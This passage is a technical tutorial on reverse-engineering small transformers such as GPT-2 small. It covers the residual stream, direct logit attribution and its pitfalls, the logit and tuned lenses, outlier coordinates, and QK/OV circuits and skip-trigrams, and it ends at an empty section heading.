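# Reverse-engineering small transformers: the residual stream, attention-head composition and path patching

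## Transformers, and what it means to find a circuit in one

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of it. Training adjusts the network's weights, which number in the hundreds of millions even in a small model, until the predictions are good. Nobody writes the procedure that the trained weights carry out, and mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to turning a compiled binary back into readable source code. The researchers' motive is that developers and users keep discovering abilities in large models, some of them harmful, years after training, and a readable account of the computation might explain such behaviour or help people anticipate it.

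In circuit analysis, researchers divide a model into pieces, work out which pieces pass information to which, and check their account by intervening in the model.

### One sentence through a transformer

Most readers would complete the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) used sentences of this form to study GPT-2 small, the smallest of the four models presented in OpenAI's *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu et al., 2019). GPT-2 is a decoder-only transformer, which has a single stack of layers that predicts text from left to right, without the separate encoder that the original transformer had for translation.

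Before the model runs, a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens and was built by byte-pair encoding, which starts with the 256 possible bytes and repeatedly merges common adjacent pairs. Frequent strings therefore get their own token, while rare ones are split into several. A space is usually grouped with the word after it. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Ralph", which can be one token after a space but splits into "R" and "alph" at the start of a paragraph. The sentence about Mary and John has 14 tokens, one for each word and one for the comma.

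The model then turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers by taking that token's column of the embedding matrix $W_E$, which has one column for every vocabulary entry. GPT-2 adds a second vector that depends only on the token's position. The 14 sums, one per position, are the starting state of the residual stream. Every layer adds its output to the vector at each position. At this stage, the vector at the final "to" holds information only about the word "to" and about position 14. To predict "Mary" there, the model has to bring in information from an earlier position.

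Attention layers do this, and they are the only part of the model that does. An attention layer consists of several heads working in parallel, 12 of them in GPT-2 small. Write $x_i$ for the vector at position $i$. A head computes three shorter vectors at each position, each with 64 numbers: a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. The dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at position $j$, divided by a fixed constant that many papers leave out of their formulas, gives a score for how strongly position $i$ should draw on position $j$. The softmax function turns the scores for the current and all earlier positions into positive weights that sum to one. Those weights are the attention pattern $A$. The head's output is then

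$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V x_j .$$

Suppose one head, at the final "to", puts a weight of 0.6 on "Mary" and spreads the rest thinly over the other tokens. The vector it adds to the stream at "to" is then mostly a transformed copy of the vector from Mary's position.

Next, an MLP layer processes each position separately, so it moves no information between positions. One matrix expands the 768 numbers to 3,072 (the usual ratio is four to one), a non-linear function called GeLU acts on each of these "neurons", and another matrix reduces the result to 768 numbers, which the layer adds to the stream. GPT-2 small has 12 of these pairs of attention and MLP layers, one after another.

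GPT-2 also applies layer normalisation to the input of every attention and MLP layer, and once more at the end. This operation subtracts the vector's average from each entry, divides by a measure of the entries' spread, and scales and shifts each entry by learned amounts. This keeps the numbers in a range where training works well.

Finally the unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the last vector at each position into 50,257 scores, one for every token that might come next. These scores are the logits. Softmax, the same function that the heads use, converts them into probabilities: if $\ell_t$ is the logit of token $t$, then

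$$p(t) = \frac{e^{\ell_t}}{\sum_u e^{\ell_u}} .$$

The table gives the symbols with their sizes in GPT-2 small.

| Symbol | Size | Role |
|---|---|---|
| $W_E$ | 768 × 50,257 | turns a token into a vector |
| $W_Q$, $W_K$ | 64 × 768, one pair per head | produce the query and the key |
| $W_V$ | 64 × 768, one per head | produces the value |
| $W_O$ | 768 × 64, one per head | returns the head's result to the residual stream |
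| $A$ | 14 × 14 for the example sentence, one per head | attention pattern: row $i$ holds the weights that position $i$ puts on each position |
| $W_U$ | 50,257 × 768 | turns a final vector into logits |

The layout follows Elhage and colleagues, who write each position's vector as a column and put the matrix on its left. Other papers write vectors as rows and multiply on the right, which transposes every matrix. *Formulation* (Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii, 2024), a set of course notes that compares the notation of several papers, warns that the row convention confuses mathematicians. Each head's label gives its layer and then its number within that layer, both counted from zero, so head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, and the last head in GPT-2 small is 11.11.

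### Logit difference

Someone who wants to know how the model chooses "Mary" needs a number that tracks the choice. The probability of "Mary" is an obvious candidate, but it depends on the logits of all the other tokens too, including many that have nothing to do with either name. Wang and colleagues mainly use the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the wrong one. From the softmax formula,

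$$\ell_{\text{Mary}} - \ell_{\text{John}} = \ln \frac{p(\text{Mary})}{p(\text{John})},$$

so the logit difference measures how far the model favours one name over the other and ignores everything else. A change that raises both logits equally leaves it where it was.

Wang and colleagues found a mean logit difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small over 100,000 such sentences. In a sentence with that difference, the right name is about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but the mean probability of the right name was only 49%, because much of the remaining probability went to words other than the two names. The logit difference ignores those words and measures only the choice between the names, which is what the researchers wanted to explain.

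### Where the idea of a circuit came from

A correct answer does not show which method the model used. On the sentence above, "output the name that occurs only once" and "output the first name in the sentence" both give "Mary". Wang and colleagues can separate those two rules by behaviour alone, because their data include sentences in which the first two names are swapped. Other methods would give the same answer on every test sentence and differ only in how the model computes it. Reverse-engineering a model means finding the method its weights implement, in terms a person can follow and in enough detail to predict the effects of altering the model.

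Researchers first tried this systematically on image models. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) introduced a series of articles in the online journal *Distill* about InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. It presented three claims, all labeled speculative. The first is that the basic units of a neural network are features, such as a curve or a floppy ear, and that each feature corresponds to a direction in a layer's activations, often a single neuron. The second is that the weights between features form circuits, which people can study rigorously. The third is that similar features and circuits appear in different models, though Olah and colleagues said they had only anecdotal evidence for this.

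Their evidence on circuits was more detailed. InceptionV1 contains a family of neurons that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each neuron preferring a different orientation. Much of their input comes from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer. A 5 × 5 grid of weights connects an early detector to a late one of the same orientation, and the positive weights in that grid trace out a curve. The late neuron activates when the earlier layer detects short stretches of curve at the right places along the arc, and stretches with the opposite orientation suppress it. Olah and colleagues then set weights by hand according to this description, and the hand-made neurons behaved much like the trained ones. This was a demanding test, because a mistaken account of the weights would probably have produced a detector that failed.

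Other neurons were harder to interpret. One responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues traced such mixtures to superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons.

### Two definitions of a circuit

Olah and colleagues define a circuit as a graph of features. Its nodes are neurons, or directions made by combining neurons, and its edges are the weights between them. In one such circuit, wheels low in the input window and car windows above them excite the car detector. Researchers have to establish what each node means, but they can read the weights directly from the network.

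Wang and colleagues use "circuit" in a coarser sense, to mean a subgraph of the model's computational graph that is responsible for some behaviour. Each node in the computational graph is a term that the model computes, and each edge shows one term feeding into another. A circuit's nodes are components such as attention heads, and in their experiments each node is one head at one token position. One claim about such a circuit is that head 8.6 influences what head 9.9 attends to at the final word. To measure how well a circuit performs by itself, they ablate everything outside it. An ablation removes a component's contribution by setting its output to zero, to an average, or to its value on another input.

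The component graph has a large practical advantage because its nodes come with the architecture. Researchers can ask which of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small matter for choosing a name without first identifying the model's features. But a list of heads is not yet an explanation, and further experiments are needed to find out what each head contributes and what is in the vector it passes on. Wang and colleagues' circuit is also narrower in scope than Olah and colleagues' description of the curve detectors. It accounts for one behaviour on sentences from 15 templates, and the same heads may do something else on other text, whereas the curve-detector description rests on weights that stay the same for every photograph. In transformer research of this kind, an unqualified "circuit" means the graph of components.

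### Why the models are small, and what the 2021 framework leaves out

Elhage and colleagues judged GPT-3, with its 96 layers, far too complex to start with. They instead trained transformers with zero, one or two layers and no MLP layers, hoping to find simple patterns that would recur in larger models. Most of these toy models have 12 heads per layer with 64 numbers per head, which makes their residual stream 768 numbers wide, the same as in GPT-2 small.

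GPT-2 small was the next step up, a language model in its own right, trained on ordinary web text but still small enough to examine head by head. Radford and colleagues list it at 117 million parameters, while the model card on Hugging Face, which hosts the weights, gives 124 million. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that the leading models in 2022 were already orders of magnitude larger.

Besides limiting the number of layers, Elhage and colleagues' 2021 framework leaves biases, layer normalisation and MLP layers out of its equations. They call the first two omissions "more superficial" than the third. Biases, the constants that a layer adds to its result, can be replaced exactly. If the residual stream has one extra entry that always equals 1, ordinary weights acting on that entry can do everything a bias does.

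The argument mostly holds for layer normalisation. Subtracting the average and applying the learned scaling are both fixed linear operations, so they can merge into the neighbouring weight matrices, and the learned shift counts as a bias. Only the division by the spread depends on the input. It multiplies the whole vector by a single number, which can pass through a chain of matrix multiplications without changing anything else. But contributions that pass through different layers pick up different factors, so their sizes are hard to compare. Wang and colleagues ran into the same difficulty at GPT-2 small's final normalisation when they measured how far a head's output pushes towards a given name. They tried to approximate the scaling, found the approximations complicated, and got similar correlations with or without them, so "superficial" seems fair for that measurement, at least.

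Elhage and colleagues call leaving out the MLP layers a "very substantive" change. They did so partly because attention heads have no counterpart in image models like InceptionV1 and are easier to study in isolation. They also admit that they had made little progress on understanding MLP neurons, and describe this as a major weakness of the work. MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Less than the remaining third can be understood without them, because many heads take input from MLP layers or feed into them. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found that the model still chose the right name when they knocked out any single MLP layer except the first. When they knocked out every MLP layer after the first, it could no longer do the task.

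## The residual stream as a sum of contributions

Because each layer only adds to the residual stream, the vector that reaches the unembedding at the final "to" of the sentence about Mary and John is the starting vector plus every layer's output. For GPT-2 small,

$$x_{\text{final}} = e + \sum_{l=0}^{11}\Big(\sum_{h=0}^{11} a^{l,h} + m^{l}\Big),$$

where $e$ is the embedding of the token and its position, $a^{l,h}$ is the output of head $h$ in layer $l$, and $m^l$ is the output of that layer's MLP. Apart from constant biases, this is a sum of 157 vectors: one embedding, 144 heads and 12 MLP layers.

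The standard description of attention hides part of this structure because it stacks the results of all the heads in a layer into one long vector and multiplies that by a single output matrix. Elhage and colleagues split the matrix into one block per head, so the same product can be written as a sum of separate head outputs.

The sum is exact even though MLP layers are non-linear, because each term is the vector that a component produced on this input. Later terms still depend on earlier ones. For example, altering the output of head 0.3 can change every term from layer 0's MLP onwards, because that output is part of the later components' input.

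### Direct logit attribution

Leave the final layer normalisation aside for a moment. The logit of a token $t$ is then the dot product of $x_{\text{final}}$ with $u_t$, the row of $W_U$ that belongs to $t$. The dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, so with $d = u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}}$,

$$\ell_{\text{Mary}} - \ell_{\text{John}} = d \cdot e + \sum_{l,h} d \cdot a^{l,h} + \sum_{l} d \cdot m^{l}.$$

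Each component has a share of the logit difference, and computing those shares is direct logit attribution. Take a toy model with two heads and one MLP layer:

| Source | Adds to "Mary" | Adds to "John" | Share of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Head A | 2.0 | −1.0 | 3.0 |
| Head B | −0.6 | 0.5 | −1.1 |
| MLP | 1.0 | −0.4 | 1.4 |
| Total | 2.9 | −0.6 | 3.5 |

Head A accounts for most of the correct name's logit advantage over the wrong name, partly by raising the correct name's logit and partly by lowering the wrong name's. Head B shifts the output towards the wrong name.

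These shares cover only the direct effect of a component's output on the unembedding. A head whose output only steers head A's attention towards Mary's position might get a share of zero. Finding such indirect effects requires activation patching.

In the toy model the opposing share (1.1) is small beside the net total (3.5). Contributions in real models cancel much more, at least when the model is divided into small components. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, divided the logit of the predicted token among individual MLP neurons and single channels of attention heads. Across 18 models, the contributions against the predicted token had a median size of seven times the net. Because of this cancellation, the number of components that seem to matter depends heavily on which total they are measured against. One prediction rests on between 3,000 and 200,000 components when measured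 against the sum of absolute contributions, but only dozens when measured against the net. In the main model, which Oskin trained with GPT-2 small's architecture, 53 components account for 90% of the net.

One objection to the smaller count is that an analyst can reach 90% of the net while ignoring large contributions that offset each other. To check this, Oskin kept eight components at the position, set every other neuron and attention channel there to zero, and let those eight recompute. The model still produced the same token, whereas keeping eight random components did not reproduce it on any of 115 predictions. An attribution over 157 terms contains less cancellation because it uses whole heads rather than single channels, and much of the cancellation happens inside a head.

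### Freezing the layer-normalisation scale

The final layer normalisation stands between the sum and the logits. Its linear parts merge into $W_U$ and its learned shift adds a constant, which leaves the division by the spread $\sigma$ of the whole vector. Writing $c_k$ for the contributions and $d$ for the direction computed from the merged matrix,

$$\ell_{\text{Mary}} - \ell_{\text{John}} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sum_k d \cdot c_k + \text{constant}.$$

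Researchers usually take $\sigma$ from the actual run and hold it fixed, which is called "freezing" layer normalisation. The shares, each divided by this $\sigma$, then add up exactly to the logit difference the model produced. If $\sigma$ is 2 in the toy model and the constant is zero, the raw dot products are twice the figures in the table and sum to 7.0.

Freezing misleads anyone who takes a share to be the effect of removing the component. Suppose the model has another component whose output is long but at right angles to $d$, so its share is zero. Removing it might still reduce the vector's spread from 2 to 1.4, which would raise the logit difference from 3.5 to 5.0. The component was therefore lowering the logit difference by 1.5, which the attribution does not show.

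In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured this error for every head in GPT-2 small, using 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. They compared each head's frozen-scale share of the correct token's logit with its true direct effect, which they obtained by subtracting the head's output from the final vector and normalising again. The average gap was 49% of the average effect, with a 95% interval from 30% to 66%.

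That is a large error for such a common method, but Baroni and colleagues measured it on single logits, and it may be smaller for logit differences. The error equals the change in $1/\sigma$ multiplied by the dot product from the rest of the stream, so any offset common to all the logits enlarges it. Taking the difference between two logits removes that offset.

They also removed the problem by replacing the spread in each layer normalisation with a fixed average, one layer at a time, and fine-tuning the model after each replacement. For GPT-2 small this took 300 steps in all and left the loss on held-out web text 0.07 above that of a control model with the same fine-tuning. Removing a head from the stream of the altered model changes the logits by exactly the head's attributed share. Researchers can study these models in place of the originals, but Baroni and colleagues advise caution because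 the internals are similar but not identical.

Frozen scales conceal the effect of "confidence neurons" in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 medium. These neurons have large output weights but affect all logits about equally, so their share of any logit difference is close to zero. They act through $\sigma$ by changing the length of the final vector. A longer vector is divided by a larger $\sigma$, which shrinks the gaps between logits and makes the prediction less confident. When Baroni and colleagues fixed three of these neurons at their average activation, the original model's loss changed clearly, but the loss of the version without layer normalisation did not change at all. That version was also markedly overconfident, though the neurons probably account for only part of this.

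### Reading the whole stream at one layer

Attribution splits the final vector by source. An older technique takes the running total at some intermediate layer and converts it into token scores as though the model ended there. It comes from a blog post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2020), *interpreting GPT*, who named it the logit lens. If $x^{(l)}$ is the stream after layer $l$,

$$\text{LogitLens}(x^{(l)}) = W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(x^{(l)}).$$

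In the toy model, with the scale frozen at its final value, the lens gives a logit difference of 0.2 at the embedding, 2.1 after the two heads and 3.5 after the MLP. The change from one reading to the next is the total attribution of the layer between them. On a real model this correspondence is only approximate, because the lens recalculates the scale at every layer. The lens shows the depth at which the logit difference grows in favor of "Mary", while attribution shows which heads are responsible.

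In the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, nostalgebraist found that very early layers sometimes gave nonsense, later ones gave words of roughly the right kind, and the middle layers often already ranked the final answer high. After "GPT-3, an", for instance, the early guesses included "enormous" and "massive". Other predictions appeared late. In a text that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma", the model predicted the second "plasma" only in the very last layers, even though the words before it were an exact repeat.

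The architecture doesn't guarantee that the lens will work. A model could rotate its vectors between layers and undo the rotation before each computation. It would predict the same tokens, but every intermediate reading would be gibberish. The blog post explains that leaving the input unchanged is easiest for a residual layer to do, and that the usual penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones. These are only tendencies, and later models departed from them.

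Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the logit lens failed to give plausible predictions for BLOOM, GPT-Neo and the smallest OPT model. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT, its top prediction was often the input token. It was also biased, systematically giving some words more probability and others less than the final output did. For most layers of GPT-Neo 2.7B this bias was 4 or 5 bits, while the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differed by 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

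There are two causes, and both follow from the sum. Reading the stream early amounts to setting every later contribution to zero, but the later layers add vectors whose average is far from zero, so the lens leaves out a large constant that the unembedding relies on. Features can also change direction from layer to layer, which Belrose and colleagues call representational drift. Their tuned lens corrects both with a learned matrix $A_l$ and vector $b_l$ for each layer:

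$$\text{TunedLens}(x^{(l)}) = \text{LogitLens}(A_l x^{(l)} + b_l).$$

They train $A_l$ and $b_l$ so that the lens's predictions match the model's final distribution, and leave the model unchanged. These predictions have much lower bias and perplexity (a measure of how badly the lens predicts the next token) than those of the logit lens.

A translator trained to predict the final output may rely on information in the stream that correlates with the answer but that the model never uses. Belrose and colleagues tested for this by finding the directions that most affect the lens and removing them from the model's hidden states. Those directions tended to have an unusually strong effect on the model's output too. This is decent evidence that the lens relies mostly on features the model uses, but it does not establish that the model's prediction is already fixed at the layer where the lens first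 shows it.

All three methods use the unembedding to interpret the residual stream, so they may miss much of what the stream contains. In a single-author forum post from 2026, Guda reports that the predicted token's direction is 84 to 87 degrees from the main axes along which the stream varies between prompts.

### How later layers pick out earlier contributions

Every attention and MLP layer, like the unembedding, multiplies the stream by a weight matrix, so the same algebra applies. If an early MLP layer adds $W_{\text{out}}^{(1)} a$, where $a$ holds its neurons' activations, then a later layer with input weights $W_{\text{in}}^{(2)}$ receives $W_{\text{in}}^{(2)} W_{\text{out}}^{(1)} a$ from it, up to the normalisation scale. Elhage and colleagues call the product $W_{\text{in}}^{(2)} W_{\text{out}}^{(1)}$ the virtual weights between the two layers. This matrix is not stored in the model,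 but it describes how strongly the later layer responds to the earlier one, however many layers are between them.

For example, in a two-dimensional residual stream, an early neuron with activation 3 and output weights (1, 0) adds the vector (3, 0). A later neuron with input weights (0.5, 2) receives 1.5 from it, so the virtual weight between them is 0.5. Another later neuron with input weights (0, 2) receives nothing from it. Components can therefore exchange information along some directions of the stream without affecting components that use other directions. A set of directions used in this way is called a subspace.

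The signals that components pass to each other need not have any meaning in terms of tokens. Oskin tried to match what mid-model components wrote with what later components responded to. Scoring the writers through the unembedding gave a correlation of −0.02. Scoring both sides in the later component's own terms gave 0.28 and beat a random control in 76% of cases. This match is modest, but the lenses and direct attribution would have missed it.

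### Preferred coordinates in trained models

If only virtual weights matter, the individual coordinates of the stream, such as the 447th of GPT-2 small's 768 numbers, should have no meaning of their own. If we apply any rotation $R$ to everything that layers add to the stream, and the reverse rotation wherever they take input from it, each virtual weight becomes $W_{\text{in}} R^{\top} R\, W_{\text{out}}$, which equals $W_{\text{in}} W_{\text{out}}$, and the model computes the same thing as before. Researchers usually describe this by saying that the stream has no privileged basis.

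In trained models, however, a few coordinates take much larger values than the rest. Tim Dettmers found values up to 20 times larger than any other in large transformers, and *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) reproduced the effect in a model with 200 million parameters. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 of that model's 1,280 coordinates produced values above 6 in magnitude, which is extreme for that model.

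For a test that needs no threshold they used kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are:

$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(x-\mu)^4]}{\big(\mathbb{E}[(x-\mu)^2]\big)^2}.$$

The coordinates of a randomly chosen direction in a high-dimensional space behave like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. If features point in random directions, the coordinates of the stream should therefore also have a kurtosis of 3. In the trained model, the kurtosis was far higher. It dropped almost exactly to 3 after a random rotation of the same vectors, so the original coordinates did differ from random directions.

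Elhage, Lasenby and Olah then tested possible causes. Ordinary layer normalisation treats coordinates separately in small ways, so they trained a model with a version that does not, and the tails were if anything heavier. They also considered rounding error, because adding large and small numbers in the same coordinate loses precision, but rotating the trained model's weights changed its loss by less than retraining with a different random seed would.

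The most informative experiment trained models with rotations between the layers and the residual stream. One model applied the same fixed random rotation to every vector entering or leaving the stream, so the layers computed in one set of coordinates and communicated in another. It learned as well as the baseline. Its stream had a kurtosis of about 3, but the vectors inside the layers still had heavy tails. A second model used a different rotation at each point where a layer read from or wrote to the stream. The heavy tails almost disappeared, and the model again performed as well as the baseline. Transformers evidently do not need special coordinates. Alignment with the coordinate axes arises from something inside the layers, and it grows when all the layers share the same coordinates.

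The remaining explanation was Adam, the usual training algorithm. Adam scales each weight's update by a running record of that weight's gradients, so its steps depend on the coordinates used for the weights. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah blamed Adam only provisionally, because they had ruled out the alternatives they could think of but had not trained a model with a different algorithm.

Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) ran that comparison in *From Attention to Activation*. GPT-2-style models had a kurtosis of 140 when trained with Adam, 70 with RMSProp, which also scales each weight's step separately, and about 3 with stochastic gradient descent, which does not. The model trained with stochastic gradient descent also learned most slowly and ended with the worst predictions, so its normal-looking activations could have resulted from poor training. Kaul and colleagues therefore wrote a variant of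 Adam that keeps its records in rotated coordinates, which removed the outliers with no loss of performance. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) similarly reports that lower learning rates, a larger stabilising constant in Adam, and an optimiser that does not scale along the coordinate axes all slowed the growth of kurtosis.

Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* that the large values in the residual stream help the model rescale its other coordinates. A coordinate that is huge on nearly every token increases the number by which normalisation divides, which shrinks all the other coordinates. The learned scaling then almost cancels the huge coordinate itself, with weights such as 0.006 where the average is about 1. In their experiments on a model with 2 billion parameters, capping the stream's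 values at 100 made training collapse, and a cap of 1,000 raised the final loss slightly. Giving the model an explicit gate for rescaling reduced the outliers and improved the loss.

The two accounts seem compatible. The length of a vector does not depend on the choice of coordinates, so a large fixed component in any direction could rescale the rest, and kurtosis would not detect one in a random direction. Adam would then explain why the large values line up with single coordinates, and Qiu and colleagues' account would explain why a model benefits from having them.

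The practical consequences for attribution are limited, because a rotation leaves every dot product, and therefore each contribution's share, unchanged. Outlier coordinates cause problems where the scale or overall geometry matters. Belrose and colleagues found that two outlier coordinates, introduced at a single layer of the largest Pythia model, dominated the stream's statistics from that layer on.

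### Limited room, and components that erase

The residual stream has few dimensions relative to the number of components that use it. GPT-2 small's stream has 768 dimensions, which twelve heads writing to 64 dimensions each could fill without overlapping, but the model has 144 heads and 36,864 neurons. Elhage and colleagues point out that by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the layers so far contain about 100 neurons for every dimension of the stream. Whatever a component adds stays in the stream until another component adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues suspected that some components do this, and called it memory management. They had seen hints of it in neurons whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights, and in heads that attend mainly to the current token and write back roughly the negative of what they read.

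When a later head erases an earlier head's output, the sum of contributions is still exact, but its individual terms are misleading. Suppose that, in a toy model, a later head C responds to head A's output and subtracts nine-tenths of it. Attribution lists A at 3.0 and C at −2.7. An analyst would conclude that A strongly promotes "Mary" and C strongly suppresses it, when C is only removing A's output, so little of that output reaches the logits.

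Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a real case in GELU-4L, a four-layer transformer with eight heads per layer. To follow a component's output $b$ through the stream $x$, they used the projection ratio

$$\text{PR}(x, b) = \frac{x \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2},$$

which is 1 when the output is fully present and 0 when nothing of it remains. For head 0.2 the ratio was about 1 until the end of layer 1 and fell to 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2. Six of those eight heads wrote in the opposite direction, and between them they removed about 91% of what head 0.2 had written.

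Janiak and colleagues tested whether the later heads were responding to head 0.2 or just happened to point the other way by subtracting head 0.2's output from the input to the later heads' value vectors. The ratio then stayed at 0.91, so most of the erasure depends on the six heads receiving that output. The attributions showed the same pattern over 30 text samples. Head 0.2's shares had a correlation of −0.70 with those of the erasing heads, which cancelled on average 61% of head 0.2's apparent contribution.

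Janiak and colleagues then constructed prompts to expose the error. In one, about an object "either on the top or on the", the model predicts "bottom", and attribution gives head 0.2 a substantial share of the choice of "bottom" over "top". They replaced the head's input with unrelated text 300 times. Its share hardly changed, so the head could not have been using anything in the prompt to choose the word. Four other heads with high shares lost them in the same test. Three further prompts, for which the model predicts "State", "Church" and a double underscore in Python code, gave the same result.

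The researchers chose those four words because they lie along head 0.2's usual output, so the prompts show that the error is possible but not how common it is. The main result also concerns one head in one small model. Oskin's measurements suggest the problem is wider. In the GPT-2-sized model, a vector added before the second layer kept about a tenth of its direction by the time it reached the unembedding, while one added in the last third of the model kept up to eight-tenths. If other models behave similarly, direct attribution is least reliable for early components. Janiak and colleagues recommend averaging it over prompts with different correct answers, so that a constant push towards "bottom" cancels out, and checking it with activation patching.

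## What one attention head does: where it looks and what it copies

An attention head has four weight matrices, but they only ever act in pairs. In the formula for a head's output, the attention weights $A_{ij}$ are plain numbers, so $W_O$ can move inside the sum:

$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j\le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V .$$

The same thing happens in the score with which position $i$ draws on position $j$:

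$$q_i^{\top} k_j = (W_Q x_i)^{\top} (W_K x_j) = x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K .$$

$W_{QK}$ therefore determines where the head attends, and $W_{OV}$ determines what it writes from there. Elhage and colleagues call the two products the QK circuit and the OV circuit. Queries, keys and values are only intermediate results. Multiplying $W_V$ by an invertible 64 × 64 matrix and $W_O$ by its inverse would change every value vector but leave the head's output the same.

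In GPT-2 small both products are 768 × 768 matrices, but each has a rank of at most 64. $W_V$ squeezes the 768 numbers at the source position into 64, and $W_O$ can't recover what $W_V$ left out. The head is therefore blind to at least 704 of the 768 dimensions at the source, and it writes to at most 64 dimensions at the destination. $W_{QK}$ has the same limit because queries and keys also have 64 entries. The smallest possible example has a two-dimensional residual stream and a head with one-dimensional values:

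$$W_{OV} = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

This head adds the source's first coordinate to the destination's second coordinate. It ignores the source's second coordinate. Researchers use the combined matrices only for analysis, since running a model with them would waste a lot of computation.

### Freezing the attention patterns

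In an attention-only model without layer normalisation, the softmax is the only non-linear step. Elhage and colleagues isolate it by imagining two runs of the model on the same text. The first run records every head's attention pattern, and in the second the heads use the recorded patterns instead of computing their own. With the patterns $A$ fixed, everything between the tokens and the logits is matrix multiplication and addition, so the logits are a linear function of the tokens, however many attention layers the model has. An analyst can then divide each logit exactly into contributions from individual tokens.

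That division is valid for the text that produced the patterns. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.9 on "keep", and an analyst replaces "keep" with "table" while the pattern stays frozen. The head will now pass on 0.9 times its OV circuit's output for "table", although it might barely attend to that word if its QK circuit were running. Freezing the patterns shows what the tokens contributed given where the heads attended, but explaining why they attended there requires studying the QK circuits.

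### From no layers to one layer

Write $t_i$ for the token at position $i$, as a column with a 1 in that token's entry and zeros elsewhere. A transformer with no layers turns the token into a vector and turns the vector straight into logits:

$$\ell_i = W_U W_E\, t_i .$$

No information moves between positions, so the model can at best predict from bigram statistics, which are how likely each token is to follow the current one. It can only approximate these, because $W_U W_E$ has an entry for every pair of tokens but a rank no higher than the width of the residual stream. The unembedding should not be the inverse of the embedding, because the model would then predict the token it had just received.

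Training does not always find even such simple statistics. In the experiments in *Attention with Markov*, each symbol in a sequence depended only on the one before. Single-layer transformers could learn the table of transitions directly, but they often got stuck predicting each symbol's overall frequency.

An attention layer adds one term for each head. Leaving position embeddings aside for now,

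$$\ell_i = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\; W_U W^h_{OV} W_E\, t_j .$$

Elhage and colleagues get this sum by multiplying out the layers, a step called path expansion. Each term corresponds to one route from an input token to the logits. The first term is the direct path, the same product as in the zero-layer model. With heads present, this path no longer has to match the bigram statistics by itself. It often covers pairs that general grammatical rules don't predict, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

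Each head's term involves two tables with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary.

| Circuit | Matrix | What an entry gives |
|---|---|---|
| QK | $W_E^{\top} W_{QK} W_E$ | the score with which the current token attends to an earlier token |
| OV | $W_U W_{OV} W_E$ | the change in an output token's logit when the head attends fully to an earlier token |

Combining one entry from each table gives a pattern of three tokens: a source token earlier in the text, the current token (the destination), and a possible next token whose logit changes. Elhage and colleagues call this a skip-trigram. For example, if "Israel" appears earlier and the current token is "K", the head raises the logit of "nes", because Israel's parliament is the Knesset.

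Most of the strong skip-trigrams in the one-layer models involve copying. The OV circuit raises the logit of the token the head attends to, and the QK circuit directs attention to tokens that could plausibly come next. Some heads partly specialise in words that the tokenizer sometimes splits. At the fragment "R", such a head attends to an earlier, unsplit " Ralph" and raises the logit of "alph".

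### Keep in mind, keep at bay

The two-table form makes some mistakes unavoidable. Suppose a head has learnt both "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay". At both "in" and "at", it attends to "keep" with weight 0.9. With full attention to "keep", its OV circuit would add 3 to the logits of both "mind" and "bay". The head therefore adds $0.9 \times 3 = 2.7$ to both logits after either word, so it boosts "keep ... in bay" and "keep ... at mind" as much as the correct phrases.

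The head cannot avoid this by learning different weights. Its effect has the form $f_1(\text{source}, \text{destination}) \times f_2(\text{source}, \text{output})$, and neither factor depends on both the destination and the output. With "keep" as the source, the four gains therefore form a rank-one table, but raising only the correct phrases would require a rank-two table. A second head could supply the missing part. The direct path could also lower "mind" after "at", but it would do so whether or not "keep" appeared in the text.

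Elhage and colleagues found such errors often and think the tradeoff probably benefits the model overall. They did not measure how much the errors reduce prediction accuracy or test whether larger models still make them. The example is still a good demonstration of reading weights, because it explains an odd behaviour that would be hard to understand from the outputs alone.

### Tokens compete for attention

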